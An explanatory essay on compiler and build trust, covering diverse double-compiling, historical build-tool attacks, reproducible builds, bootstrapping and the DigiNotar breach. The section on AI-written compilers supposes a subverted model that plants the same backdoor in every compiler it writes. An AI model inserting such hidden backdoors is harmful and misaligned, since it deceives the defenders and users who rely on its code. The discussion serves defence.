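As far as Wheeler knows, the first public use of diverse double-compiling by anyone else was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler from which developers can rebuild much larger systems. A backdoor in Mes could therefore spread to everything built afterwards. The developers compiled Mes on three Linux distributions (GNU Guix, Nix and Debian) with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc. The resulting Mes compiler was identical every time.

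Wheeler was delighted, but thought the choice of second compilers too narrow. Three of the tests used GCC, and the three distributions share many other components, including the Linux kernel and the standard C library. The tests would have exposed tampering with only one distribution's GCC, but could have missed a backdoor that all three GCC versions had inherited, if it recognised Mes. The later test with tcc is more valuable for this reason, though Wheeler found its details sketchy. A second compiler that predates Mes and has no connection to GCC would add more confidence than a fourth version of GCC.

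### Why a pass does not mean the compiler is harmless

A pass means that the compiler's source code describes its binary. In 2016 programmers found that Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2 was adding telemetry, code that reports on how a program runs, to the programs it compiled. It did this by default, with little documentation. Wheeler uses it as an example of behaviour that his test could not typically detect. If a company writes such a feature into its compiler's source code, the source code and the binary agree, and the compiler passes.

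Somebody then has to read the source code, which is far easier than reading a binary but still not easy. In 2003 an unknown attacker tried to slip a backdoor into the Linux kernel with two new lines that contained `=` where a reader would expect `==`. In C, `=` changes a value, while `==` only compares two values. Developers caught the backdoor because their tools flagged an unexplained change.

The reader also has to check the right source code. Suppose an attacker adds a self-reproducing backdoor to version 2 of a compiler's source code and removes it in version 3. The version 2 binary still passes the backdoor on when it compiles version 3. If a user then tests version 3 with version 2 as its parent, T faithfully translates version 2's malicious source code, stage 1 inserts the backdoor into stage 2, and stage 2 matches the infected binary of version 3. The proof is still correct, but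 its second assumption is false, because sP does not translate sA accurately. Wheeler therefore says that both sP and sA need review. He calls this a "pop-up" attack and thinks it is safest to run the test on every release before anyone compiles with it.

Outsiders usually don't have the source code needed to run this test on commercial software. Wheeler suggests that governments or other trusted organisations could run it under a confidentiality agreement and publish the hashes of the binaries that passed. Users could then check that they had the same file, but they would have to trust the organisation about what the source code contained.

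### Second compilers written by AI

Wheeler listed the shortage of second compilers as a practical obstacle to diverse double-compiling. Some languages have only one compiler, and some compilers depend on features that no other compiler supports. It was always possible to write a new compiler, which could be slow and had to compile only one program, but this was too much work for most people.

AI agents have made writing a new compiler much cheaper. In February 2026, Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude model wrote a C compiler from scratch. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler could compile version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three types of processor. A blog summary of the same name (sahilds1, 2026) adds that it compiled the database programs SQLite, Postgres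 and Redis, but could not produce the 16-bit code that older PC software uses. A compiler that can handle Linux is probably good enough to serve as T for many compilers written in C, but not for modern GCC, which is written in C++.

A defender who already has the suspect binary could have a new compiler T written for a single test, so no outside attacker could have prepared for it. This is close to the secret compiler that Wheeler recommended, and a company or government agency could easily afford it.

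But if a hundred defenders ask the same model for a compiler, all hundred compilers have the same author. They may also resemble existing ones. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review by Chris Lattner, creator of the widely used C compiler Clang, who likened Claude's compiler to "a competent textbook implementation". The test can tolerate a T that makes common mistakes, so similar design is not a serious problem in itself. It would be more worrying if someone had subverted the model, or the company that runs it, so that the model wrote the same backdoor into every compiler.

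The deception would work only if the model knew about the backdoor in A and reproduced its effect exactly. That would be very difficult if somebody else had planted the backdoor, but much easier if the same model had also worked on A, which is becoming more likely as AI writes more of the world's software. Unlike Thompson's backdoor, this one would be visible in T's source code, but only to someone who read the 100,000 lines.

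The agents wrote Claude's compiler in Rust, so T's binary also depends on the long chain of earlier Rust binaries used to build today's Rust compiler. However, a backdoor planted in one of those binaries would have to recognise a compiler that did not exist at the time.

How many independent checks a hundred such compilers provide therefore depends on the attacker. If the attacker tampered with A but never had access to the model, even one of these compilers is a strong check, and a better one than another version of GCC. But a hundred of them are barely a better check than one if the attacker controls the model. A defender worried about both kinds of attacker could use compilers from rival companies' models, build them with different tools, and include at least one compiler that people wrote before language models existed.

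## Attacks on build tools, and reproducible builds as the response

Since Thompson's lecture, the best-known attacks on build tools have used easier methods than a compiler that corrupts the next version of itself. Attackers have tampered with, for example, a library that the compiler adds to every program, an unofficial copy of a development kit, and a source file that they changed for a few minutes during the build. Diverse double-compiling tests a compiler's binary, so it would have missed the last of these attacks, because the compiler was sound. Developers have therefore developed a broader defence, in which several parties repeat the whole build and compare the results.

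### Delphi, Xcode and SolarWinds

On 12 August 2009 a Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified Induc, a virus that spread through Delphi, a programming language popular in Russia and Brazil. The discovery began with a question on a Russian forum about an unexplained error. A few people there had noticed that a certain application modified the user's copy of Delphi every time it ran, but nobody had investigated further, according to Alekseev's account on the EurekaLog blog (2009). Induc looked for Delphi versions 4 to 7 on the computer. It copied the source code of a standard library called SysConst, added itself to the copy, compiled it, replaced the clean library with the result and deleted the altered source. Every program that the developer compiled afterwards contained the virus and could infect the Delphi installation of any other developer who ran it.

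Induc had spread for about a year before anyone identified it, largely because it did nothing but spread. Securelist's *A short history of Induc* reports that it was among the 70 most common malicious programs the day after the antivirus company Kaspersky began detecting it, and that there might be millions of copies. Infected programs included the messaging client QIP and several Brazilian programs for stealing bank details, whose developers had evidently caught the virus themselves. QIP checked its own integrity at startup, but the virus had been inserted during compilation, so the checksum covered it too. Removing the virus made QIP fail this check and stop working correctly.

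XcodeGhost, which Chinese developers disclosed in September 2015, spread through unofficial copies of Xcode, Apple's official tool for making iPhone apps. Xcode took up nearly 3 gigabytes, and downloading it from Apple's servers could be very slow in China. About six months earlier, somebody had posted links on popular developer forums to copies on Baidu's file-sharing service. Palo Alto Networks downloaded these copies and reported in *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* that all versions from 6.1 to 6.4 contained extra files. One had the name of a standard Apple component, CoreServices, and was in a folder that Xcode searches by default, so Xcode built it into the developers' apps. The apps passed Apple's review and sent the phone's name, country and other details to the attackers. Palo Alto Networks first confirmed two infected apps. A day later, its *Malware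 XcodeGhost Infects 39 iOS Apps, Including WeChat* raised the count to 39, and another security company, FireEye, eventually put it at about 4,000, as The Register (2015) reported.

Unlike Induc, XcodeGhost did not reproduce itself. An infected app did not spread the code to other copies of Xcode, so a developer could fix the problem by installing Apple's own version and recompiling. Checking Apple's digital signature on the download would have revealed the extra files.

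The attack on SolarWinds took place inside the victim's own build system. The company makes Orion, software with which many large companies and US government agencies manage their networks. The attackers got into its development systems on 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The program that they later installed there, SUNSPOT, probably dates from February 2020. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the firms that investigated the breach, describes how it worked:

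1. Once a second, SUNSPOT looked for a running copy of MsBuild, the Microsoft program that manages a build.
2. When it found one, it read the instructions given to MsBuild to see whether the job was Orion.
3. It checked the hash of one source file against the value the attackers expected. If the developers had changed that file, SUNSPOT left it alone, probably because a mismatched replacement could have caused a build error that somebody would investigate.
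4. It saved the original file and put in its place a version containing a backdoor, SUNBURST.
5. When the build ended, it restored the original.

SolarWinds' developers could have read their source code before and after the build without seeing anything wrong. The attackers had also switched off compiler warnings around their own lines so that none would appear in the build logs. Up to 18,000 customers installed the infected updates, though only a few hundred received further malware, according to SecurityWeek. FireEye uncovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own network. SC Media reports that two customers had earlier sent SolarWinds support inquiries that looked in hindsight like signs of the attack. SUNSPOT, the malware that inserted the backdoor during the build, did not reproduce itself. It stayed on the build server, where a scheduled task started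 it whenever the machine booted.

In 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. It stole a maintainer's credentials and used them to publish altered versions of the maintainer's other packages. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that each infected package still contained its malicious source code, where a reviewer could find it, and that rebuilding the package from the original source removed the infection. Thompson's backdoor does not appear in the source code, and rebuilding from the original source does not remove it.

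### A self-reproducing backdoor outside the compiler

Malka and colleagues also built their own attack, which is much closer to Thompson's. They tampered with a copy of `strip`, a small utility that removes unneeded information from finished binaries. NixOS, a version of Linux, runs `strip` by default on the programs it builds, including each new copy of `strip`. The tampered copy was among the twenty or so ready-made programs from which a NixOS build starts. When NixOS compiled a new `strip` from clean source code, the tampered copy added the malicious code to it, and the new copy did the same to its successor.

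They then built a complete graphical installer. Of the 3,791 programs in it that they could start from the command line, 3,790 carried the malicious code. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip `strip`. Everything built successfully, and the installer passed all of NixOS's functional tests, partly because the code stayed silent whenever it detected a build in progress.

Rewriting source code can break Thompson's backdoor but does not affect this one, which checks only whether it is running under the name `strip`. It also works on programs in any language. Diverse double-compiling misses it if both compared binaries have passed through the same `strip`, because both then contain the same addition. Wheeler suggested treating more of the system as part of the compiler, which would solve this if the tester included the right tools. Malka and colleagues examined close to forty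 utilities and found one other, `patchelf`, that could carry the attack in the same way. The file-copying programs `install` and `cp` were plausible carriers.

### Making a build reproducible

A rebuild can expose tampering only if honest builds always give the same file, and by default they often do not. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about Debian, gives the usual definition that a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the result. Among the common reasons builds are not reproducible, he emphasizes timestamps most and also names build paths.

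Imagine that Anna and Ben both compile the same small program on their own computers. Their files could differ for several reasons, each of which has a standard remedy:

| What varies | Anna's and Ben's builds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The program stores the moment of compilation | Store the date of the last change to the source code instead |
| Folder | Error messages mention `/home/anna` or `/home/ben` | Build in a folder with a fixed name, or replace the path with a fixed text |
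| File order | Ben's disk lists the same files in a different order | Sort the names before packing the files |
| Time zone | A date falls on Monday for Anna and Tuesday for Ben | Use one time zone for every build |
| Tools | Ben has a newer compiler | Record the exact versions and install those |

Finding these differences is slow work. In July 2026 Debian added to its catalogue of known causes a tool that writes the build date into its output and a font editor whose output depends on the time zone, according to the monthly report of Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this effort. The project's developers use a program, disorderfs, that shuffles the order of files so that a hidden dependence on the order shows up during testing. Another program, diffoscope, unpacks two files that should be identical and shows where they differ.

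Once a package is reproducible, checking it needs no human judgement. When Debian's servers build a package, they save a list of the versions of all the tools they used. An independent rebuilder fetches the source code and that list, installs the same versions on a clean minimal system, and builds the package again. It then compares the hash of its result with the hash of the package Debian distributes. A program called rebuilderd automates this for one package after another.

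### When one of five rebuilders disagrees

Suppose Debian distributes a package whose hash begins with 4f2a, and five organisations rebuild it. Four of them get 4f2a, but the fifth, Elm, gets 91c7. If someone had tampered with the package only on Debian's build server, all five hashes would differ from Debian's, so the cause must be something else. Elm's machine may differ in a way nobody has noticed, such as its number of processor cores. Someone may have broken into Elm. Or Elm may have the only clean result, because Debian and the other four used a tampered tool. The `strip` attack could produce this pattern if Elm had started from different binaries.

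A majority vote would give the wrong answer in the last case, so the operators have to look for the cause. Elm first builds the package again. If it gets another new hash, the build is unstable, and the reason is probably harmless. If it gets 91c7 again, the operators can compare the two versions with diffoscope. A different date would be easy to explain, but a block of extra instructions in Debian's copy would not. Elm and one of the other rebuilders can then exchange their tools and repeat the build. If the other machine now produces 91c7, the cause is in the tools, and the operators can find which one by replacing them one at a time. Outsiders can check Elm's findings by repeating each step.

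In the meantime, a user's computer needs a simpler rule. The Mail Archive lists the release of repro-threshold, a tool that connects rebuilders' results to Debian's package installer. If an installer accepts a package only when at least k of n rebuilders confirm it, an attacker must control k rebuilders to get a tampered package accepted, or n − k + 1 to block a good one. With five rebuilders and a threshold of four, the attacker needs four to deceive the user and two to block an update, and a differing result from Elm alone would not stop the installation. With a threshold of five, the attacker needs all five to deceive the user, but a single faulty machine can delay a security fix.

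However, these numbers apply only to attacks on the rebuilders. If the attacker has tampered with a tool that all five download, all five will confirm the package even though the attacker controls none of them.

### How much software reproduces, and who checks

According to Levsen, in May 2026 rebuilders could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in forky, the next version of Debian, and 98.3% of the packages that are the same on every type of processor. These tests copy Debian's original build conditions as closely as possible. In a stricter test that varies the conditions on purpose, Reproducible Builds found 36,485 packages, or 95.4%, reproducible in June. Another 3.3% gave differing results, and most of the rest did not build.

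Debian has also begun to enforce reproducible builds. *Bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that Debian's software now keeps a package out of the next version if it is new and cannot be reproduced, or if it used to be reproducible and no longer is. In a follow-up message, Gevers (2026) accepted that there would be exceptions. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

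The figures are much lower for Python packages. Dietrich and colleagues, whose results Reproducible Builds summarises, studied 12,180 popular releases with two automatic rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published files. The researchers also wrote a program that ignores differences it classes as harmless. It accepted 60.2% and 78.9%, respectively, of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source code. The program is useful, but unlike a comparison of hashes, it requires users to trust its rules about what is harmless.

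Software can also stop being reproducible over time. In one study, researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, that had been reproducible when F-Droid published them. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those came out identical, so about 78% of the total were still reproducible. The main reason for failure was that a component the app needed had disappeared.

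Few organisations publish independent rebuilds. Levsen counted five or six public installations of rebuilderd for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora, roughly a dozen in total for three systems with very many users. These counts exclude people who rebuild privately. He asked his audience to set up more: "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" Some organisations run their own systems. F-Droid rebuilds apps before publishing them, and IzzyOnDroid, another Android catalogue, covered two thirds of its apps by mid-2026, according to Reproducible Builds (2026). Google started a rebuilding project for open-source packages in 2025, and reproducible builds became an official goal for SUSE's Enterprise Linux, as Reproducible Builds (2025) reported. Most Debian users can run a command that looks up the rebuilders' results for the packages on their own machine. In Levsen's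 example, it found that 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Reproducible builds don't solve Thompson's problem, because every rebuilder may start with the same compromised compiler. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) explains that Debian historically compiled each new version of GCC with the GCC from its previous release. Developers of bootstrappable builds try to replace the start of this chain with something small enough for a person to read.

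GNU Guix went furthest with this in 2023. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that more than 22,000 packages now descended from a program of 357 bytes. The program, called hex0, does little more than turn pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Its source code contains lines like this:

```
58 # POP_EAX ; Get the number of arguments
```

The digits `58` stand for one byte of the binary, and the rest is a comment explaining what the byte does. A patient reader can check all 357 bytes against the source code by hand, which nobody could do with a compiler as large as GCC.

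From hex0, the developers build a series of more capable tools. The first few accept slightly more convenient notations for machine code. They lead to a very simple C compiler and then to M2-Planet, a better one that can compile GNU Mes, the compiler on which developers tried diverse double-compiling. Mes compiles tcc, which leads to GCC 2.95.3, then GCC 4.9.4 and eventually a modern GCC. The old versions are necessary because building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8, released in 2013, and a chain that starts from hex0 doesn't have one yet.

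The 357 bytes cover only the programs from which the compilers descend, not everything that runs during the build. Guix still used a prebuilt copy of Guile, a programming-language system, to direct the first steps. This copy was about 25 mebibytes, more than 70,000 times as large as hex0, and the developers were looking for a way to remove it. The method still makes the `strip` attack considerably harder. That attack needs a tampered `strip` among the initial binaries, but Guix compiles its first `strip` from source, so an attacker would have to hide malicious code in Guile or the operating system.

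Repeating such a build no longer takes much time. GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) record a June 2026 discussion among developers about shpack, a project that builds GCC 4.7 starting from a few hundred bytes. One of them ran it in just under two minutes.

Another possible starting point is the shell, the program that carries out typed commands on Unix-like systems. In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau told GNU Guix developers that he had submitted a master's thesis on the idea (GNU Guix, *IRC channel logs*, 2026). The following month he asked a wider audience for comments (Huberdeau, *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, 2026). His compiler, pnut, translates C into a readable shell script. Because pnut is itself written in C, it can translate its own source code into a readable script that works as a C compiler and runs on any shell that follows the POSIX standard. A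 user can use this script to build a second version of pnut that produces ordinary binaries, then tcc, and then GCC. In February the steps as far as tcc worked, and Huberdeau was packaging them so that others could repeat them.

A shell is far larger than 357 bytes, so nobody can check it by hand. When a developer raised this circularity, Huberdeau answered in the Guix logs that many people had written shells independently, so users could run the script on several of them and compare the results, as in diverse double-compiling. This defends well against a backdoor in one shell, but less well if the same compiler produced all the shells, as in Wheeler's objection to the tests on Mes.

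A formally verified compiler reduces what users have to trust in another way. The compiler for the programming language CakeML has a machine-checked proof that the binaries it produces behave as their source code specifies. A proof about the compiler's source code alone would not rule out Thompson's attack, so CakeML's developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, a program that checks proofs, and obtained a theorem about the resulting binary. Users no longer need to review the compiler's source code or trust an older compiler to have translated it. They still have to trust the formal definition of the language, the mathematical model of the processor, the small core of HOL4 that checks each step, and the system on which HOL4 ran. Those parts are much smaller than a whole compiler and the earlier compilers used to build it. However, the proof took years of specialist work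 and helps only with programs written in CakeML.

### The xz backdoor

The xz attacker was one of the project's maintainers, and so did not need to tamper with anybody's build tools. The compression program xz includes a library, liblzma, that is part of the remote-login server ssh on some Linux systems. Malka (2025) recounts in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that somebody using the name Jia Tan worked a backdoor into liblzma over three years. The backdoor allowed an attacker to run commands remotely on affected machines. It was released with version 5.6.0 in late February 2024 and 5.6.1 on 9 March, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024).

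Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor by accident. According to Cox in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, he noticed that ssh on his Debian machine was using more processor time than normal to reject routine password-guessing attempts from the internet. He traced the problem to liblzma and published a warning on 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

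The backdoor had two parts. Most of the malicious code was in xz's public repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data, as Patrakov (2024) showed in a reply to Freund. The other part, which extracted this code and added it to the library during the build, was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source code that maintainers publish and distributions build from. These archives normally contain some generated files that aren't in the repository, so an addition was easy to overlook.

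Five honest rebuilders working from the release archive would all have produced the same backdoored library and confirmed one another's results. Neither starting from hex0 nor using a verified compiler would have helped, because the source code was already malicious and the compiler would have translated it correctly.

Comparing the archive with the repository could have exposed the second part. Malka proposes building xz twice, once from the maintainer's archive and once from an independent copy of the source code, and checking whether the binaries match. If they do, the extra files in the archive made no difference to the result. The xz binaries would have differed, as long as the test looked like an ordinary Debian or Red Hat package build, because the backdoor activated only in those builds.

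Recreating the archive itself is difficult. In *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, Josefsson (2025) tried to do so for an xz release but gave up because he could not recreate the set of tools that the maintainer had used. Even finding the right version in a repository can be difficult. Li and colleagues studied 2,984 Python packages and found that version labels were enough to identify the right version for 85% of them. Auditing the rest would have meant examining more than 10.3 million recorded changes, but a method based on the files' contents reduced that to under 65,000. In March 2026, Debian gained a service called debaudit for checking its source packages, as Giraud reported on Debian's news site.

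The disguised test files are a different problem. They were public in the repository, but nobody can read compressed data. A rebuilder could delete all the test files and build the program again. If the files are only for testing, the binary should stay the same, and in xz's case it would have changed. But if Jia Tan had hidden the whole backdoor in the library's ordinary source code, no comparison of builds would have revealed it, and only a person or a tool examining that code could have found it.

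The methods would have had very different results against the attacks described above. The table shows these results, assuming that an honest build of each program would have been reproducible.

| Attack | Would an independent rebuild have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Induc | Yes, on a machine without an infected copy of Delphi |
| XcodeGhost | Yes, with a copy of Xcode from Apple |
| SUNSPOT | Yes, on a clean build server, but outsiders lacked Orion's source code |
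| `strip` demonstration | Only if the rebuilder started from other binaries |
| xz | Not from the release archive, but possibly from the repository |

### What users still have to trust

Someone who rebuilt a whole system from hex0 would still depend on the people who reviewed its many millions of lines of source code. The build would also need an operating system to run on, and Guix's developers listed the Linux kernel among the daunting tasks they still faced.

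The hardware that runs build tools can also be compromised. Rebuilding a program on processors from different manufacturers can expose a chip that interferes with compilation, because the chips would all have to corrupt the file in the same way to escape detection. This can't detect a chip that leaves the build alone and acts only when the finished program runs, since every hash will be correct. Researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated such a processor, A2, in 2016. The malicious part can be as small as a single gate, one of the huge number of basic switching circuits in a processor, and it responds only to an unlikely sequence of events. Wheeler notes that a single employee at a chip factory could plant it.

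Checking chips is also a legal problem. Designers often buy ready-made circuit blocks from suppliers who typically forbid them to find out what is inside, so the designers may not know what a correct chip should look like. Wheeler sees some hope in a 2019 X-ray technique that could map an entire chip without damaging it, which would let designers compare the finished chip with their plans. Manufacturers and well-equipped laboratories could make this check, but a person who buys a laptop has no practical way to repeat it.

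## The DigiNotar breach of 2011

Anyone with the right tools can check a reproducible build by repeating it and comparing the hashes. In 2011 the public had no comparable way to check a certificate authority (CA). A browser could test whether a CA's signature was genuine, but outsiders could not see what else the CA had signed or whether its staff had meant to sign it. That summer an intruder took control of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA trusted by the major browsers, and issued false certificates in the names of Google, Skype, the CIA and others. Someone then used one of them to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 IP addresses, nearly all of them in Iran.

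DigiNotar began in 1998 as a private venture of Dutch notaries. It sold certificates for websites, "qualified" certificates for digital signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones, and certificates under PKIoverheid, the Dutch state's certificate system. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security company Fox-IT, gives the fullest account of the breach. Fox-IT's investigators copied disks from 265 of DigiNotar's systems.

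| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder breaks into two public web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the CA servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificates |
| 19 July | A routine test at DigiNotar reveals some of them |
| 4 August | Mass interception of Google traffic begins |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran makes the false Google certificate public |
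| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust and takes over DigiNotar's certificate operations |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

### From a public web server to the CA servers

DigiNotar's CA servers stood in a room that employees could enter only with an electronic card, a hand scan and a PIN, after passing through a pair of interlocked doors. A certificate request needed the approval of two people. The servers had their own network segment, one of 24, and nobody could connect to it directly from the internet.

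But the segments had to exchange data, because customers ordered certificates on a public website and those orders had to reach the CA servers. The firewall between the segments had 156 rules, many of them exceptions that let particular traffic through. The intruder crossed the network through machines that were allowed to connect to each other.

The public web servers ran an outdated program with known security holes. A file on one of them contained the password for a database in the office network, and the firewall let that server connect to the database. The intruder collected more passwords in the office network and then reached the CA servers' segment. This last step is the least certain because Fox-IT did not examine the workstation through which the intruder probably entered the segment.

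The intruder still needed a way to operate the CA servers from outside. These servers were not reachable from the internet, but they could open connections to DigiNotar's own web servers. The intruder installed small programs that opened such connections and carried a remote-desktop session back through them. The firewall let this traffic pass because it used the port normally reserved for encrypted web pages. The intruder could then see a CA server's screen and click through its menus.

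According to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them. The password was weak, and the servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder had compromised all eight CA servers. They list individually identified traces on only six, but administrator rights over the whole domain gave the intruder access to the other two as well.

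### Why keys locked in hardware could still sign

DigiNotar kept its CAs' private keys in a hardware security module, a device designed so that no key can leave it unencrypted. A CA server sends data to the device, which signs it and returns the result. Someone who controls the server can't copy the key, but can have anything signed while the key is active. To activate a key, an authorised employee had to insert a smartcard into the device and enter a PIN.

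DigiNotar had no records of when its employees had activated which keys. The best evidence comes from revocation lists, the signed lists of withdrawn certificates that a CA publishes at regular intervals. On six of the eight servers, the software had been producing these lists automatically. Every list needs a signature, so the keys must have been active, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues infer that employees had left them active all the time. The intruder also gave commands directly to the signing software, which bypassed the rule that two people must approve each request.

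The intruder took about a week to learn to use that software. The first attempts date from 2 July, and the intruder apparently crashed part of the system that night. On 10 July the intruder succeeded and issued 283 certificates within eleven hours. Batches of 124 followed on 18 and 20 July, bringing the known total to 531. DigiNotar told the investigators that the last batch was a copy of the one before, and that it had already taken steps to stop those certificates getting out.

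If the device worked as designed, the intruder could not take the keys and continue signing elsewhere. But a certificate remains valid after the intruder leaves, and the Google certificate would not have expired until July 2013.

The 531 false certificates carried only 53 different names, although *Analysis of 'Operation Black Tulip'*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes false certificates for hundreds of websites. Of the 531, 25 were for www.cia.gov and 22 for Skype. Another 187 bore the names of rival CAs, such as "VeriSign Root CA". None of the 333 certificates that Fox-IT recovered had a CA's powers, which would have allowed them to be used to sign further certificates without DigiNotar.

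### Why the logs proved nothing

The figure of 531 covers only the false certificates that Fox-IT could identify, and it identified them by their conspicuous names. For example, 25 were for the CIA, and a Dutch CA had no reason to issue those. A false certificate in the name of a small Dutch company would have looked like one DigiNotar normally issued.

The CA servers kept their logs on their own disks, where the intruder had full administrator rights. On the server that issued government certificates, someone had switched logging off for eight hours on the night of 1–2 July. On another server, the log had a gap of six and a half hours, beginning less than two hours after the last false certificates of 10 July. The intruder had also deleted records from the certificate databases. Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe how somebody could have left no trace by backing up the database and the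 logs, issuing some certificates, and then restoring the backup. The logs could therefore provide only hints of misuse, and no evidence that a server had not been misused.

The investigators also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate, two of them on the server for government certificates. The unmatched numbers could have come from more false certificates, or from software errors and abandoned requests.

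Records that the intruder could not easily alter were more useful. The firewall had logged almost 113 million connections in two months, and these showed much of the intruder's route. The security module kept its own log only briefly and erased it whenever somebody switched the device off. Only the certificates for card payments in shops escaped suspicion, because the smartcard that activated their key had reportedly been in a vault throughout.

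Even matching hashes did not rule out earlier tampering. Several program files that connected one CA server to the security module had suspicious dates from the night of the first experiments. Their hashes matched the manufacturer's originals, so they were clean when Fox-IT examined them. But the intruder could have replaced them, used the altered versions and then restored the originals, as SUNSPOT later did with a source file at SolarWinds.

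Older certificates could not be trusted either, because Fox-IT thought the software might be able to issue a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a legitimate one but a different key. A certificate dated 2010 might therefore have come from the intruder in July 2011. Nobody could tell the legitimate certificates from the fraudulent ones, so all of them had to be withdrawn except those for card payments.

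### The clean-up in July

DigiNotar discovered the false certificates itself, nine days after the intruder issued the first. A daily automated test was supposed to compare issued certificates with customer records, but it had stopped working. When it was running again on 19 July, it flagged certificates that no customer had ordered.

The company revoked 128 certificates at once, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July, according to Prins. It also brought in the security firm that already did its regular penetration testing and auditing. The firm found break-ins at the web servers and at one or two of the eight CA servers. By the end of July, DigiNotar believed it had the matter under control.

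But 199 of the 531 certificates were still valid, including the one for Google. A CA needs a certificate's serial number to revoke it, but the logs recorded names without serial numbers. The Google certificate's serial number survived only in a deleted database file, which Fox-IT did not recover until later.

On 28 July DigiNotar found that somebody in Iran had been checking whether one of the false certificates was valid, a sign that the intruder meant to use them. The company warned neither the public nor the government, although it was contractually required to report serious incidents affecting PKIoverheid. The cabinet later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that DigiNotar had never informed the government of the break-in. Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor* notes that the company publicly acknowledged the break-in only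 after the attacks on Google's users. If DigiNotar had alerted the browser makers on 19 July, they would have had sixteen days to block its certificates before the mass interception began.

### How the interception worked

An attacker who wants to read someone's Gmail first has to direct the victim's browser to the wrong server. Browsers look up a server's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS), whose servers keep copies of recent answers for a limited time. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely flooded Iranian DNS servers with forged answers, so that they stored a false address for Google and passed it on to users. This would explain why the number of victims repeatedly rose and then suddenly dropped, since each forged entry would eventually expire. They could not confirm this without knowing more about Iran's network.

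The attacker's server then presented the false certificate. The browser carried out the same steps as for the bookshop in the café, and each one succeeded:

- The certificate was for `*.google.com`, which covers mail.google.com and Google's other addresses, so the name matched.
- DigiNotar's signature was genuine, and the chain ended at a root CA in the browser's root store.
- The server could prove that it held the private key belonging to the certificate, because the false certificate contained a key of the attacker's choosing.

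Many browsers also sent the certificate's serial number to DigiNotar to check whether the company had revoked it. DigiNotar's server had no record of the number, so it returned "good", as the technical standard of the time prescribed for unknown numbers. It gave this response 654,313 times. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to report any certificate missing from the company's records as revoked.

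These queries also made it possible to estimate the size of the attack. They came from 298,140 different IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran according to the final report (the interim report had said more than 99%). Most of the others in a sample belonged to services that relay traffic for people elsewhere, such as the anonymity network Tor. The number of people affected could be higher or lower, because an office can share one address, one person can use several, and old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 did not send queries.

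An attacker in this position could obtain passwords, read emails and copy login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. The attacker could also use access to someone's email to reset their passwords for Facebook, Twitter and other services. DigiNotar had evidence of the attack on its own server for more than three weeks, because the server had received hundreds of thousands of queries about a certificate the company had no record of issuing.

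### The Gmail user and the auditors

The attack came to light because Google's browser, Chrome, used certificate pinning for Google's own sites. Chrome accepted a certificate from any CA in the root store for most websites, but it also compared certificates for Google's sites with information built into the browser. DigiNotar's certificate failed this comparison, and Chrome blocked the page.

On 28 August a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline described the warning on a Google support forum and posted the certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues confirm that the certificate became known through Chrome's extra check. A victim using another browser would have seen a normal page. The check covered only certificates for Google, so it would not have caught the false ones for Facebook or Skype.

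The Dutch justice inspectorate's review of the crisis, *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, reports that Germany's computer emergency team passed the forum message to its Dutch government counterpart, Govcert, at about 12:30 on 29 August. Govcert called DigiNotar, which revoked the certificate that evening. DigiNotar's software did not list the certificate, so the company had to create another with the same serial number and revoke that one.

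Many professionals were responsible for overseeing DigiNotar. Under the Dutch scheme, an accredited auditor had to approve a CA before it could issue certificates, examined it fully every three years, and checked parts of it every year. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the government's audit service, found that every public body involved had relied on this auditor. The responsible ministry assumed that DigiNotar's systems were properly separated. Auditors never came unannounced. Some audits dealt mainly with management procedures while others tested the technology, but the supervisors paid little attention to this difference.

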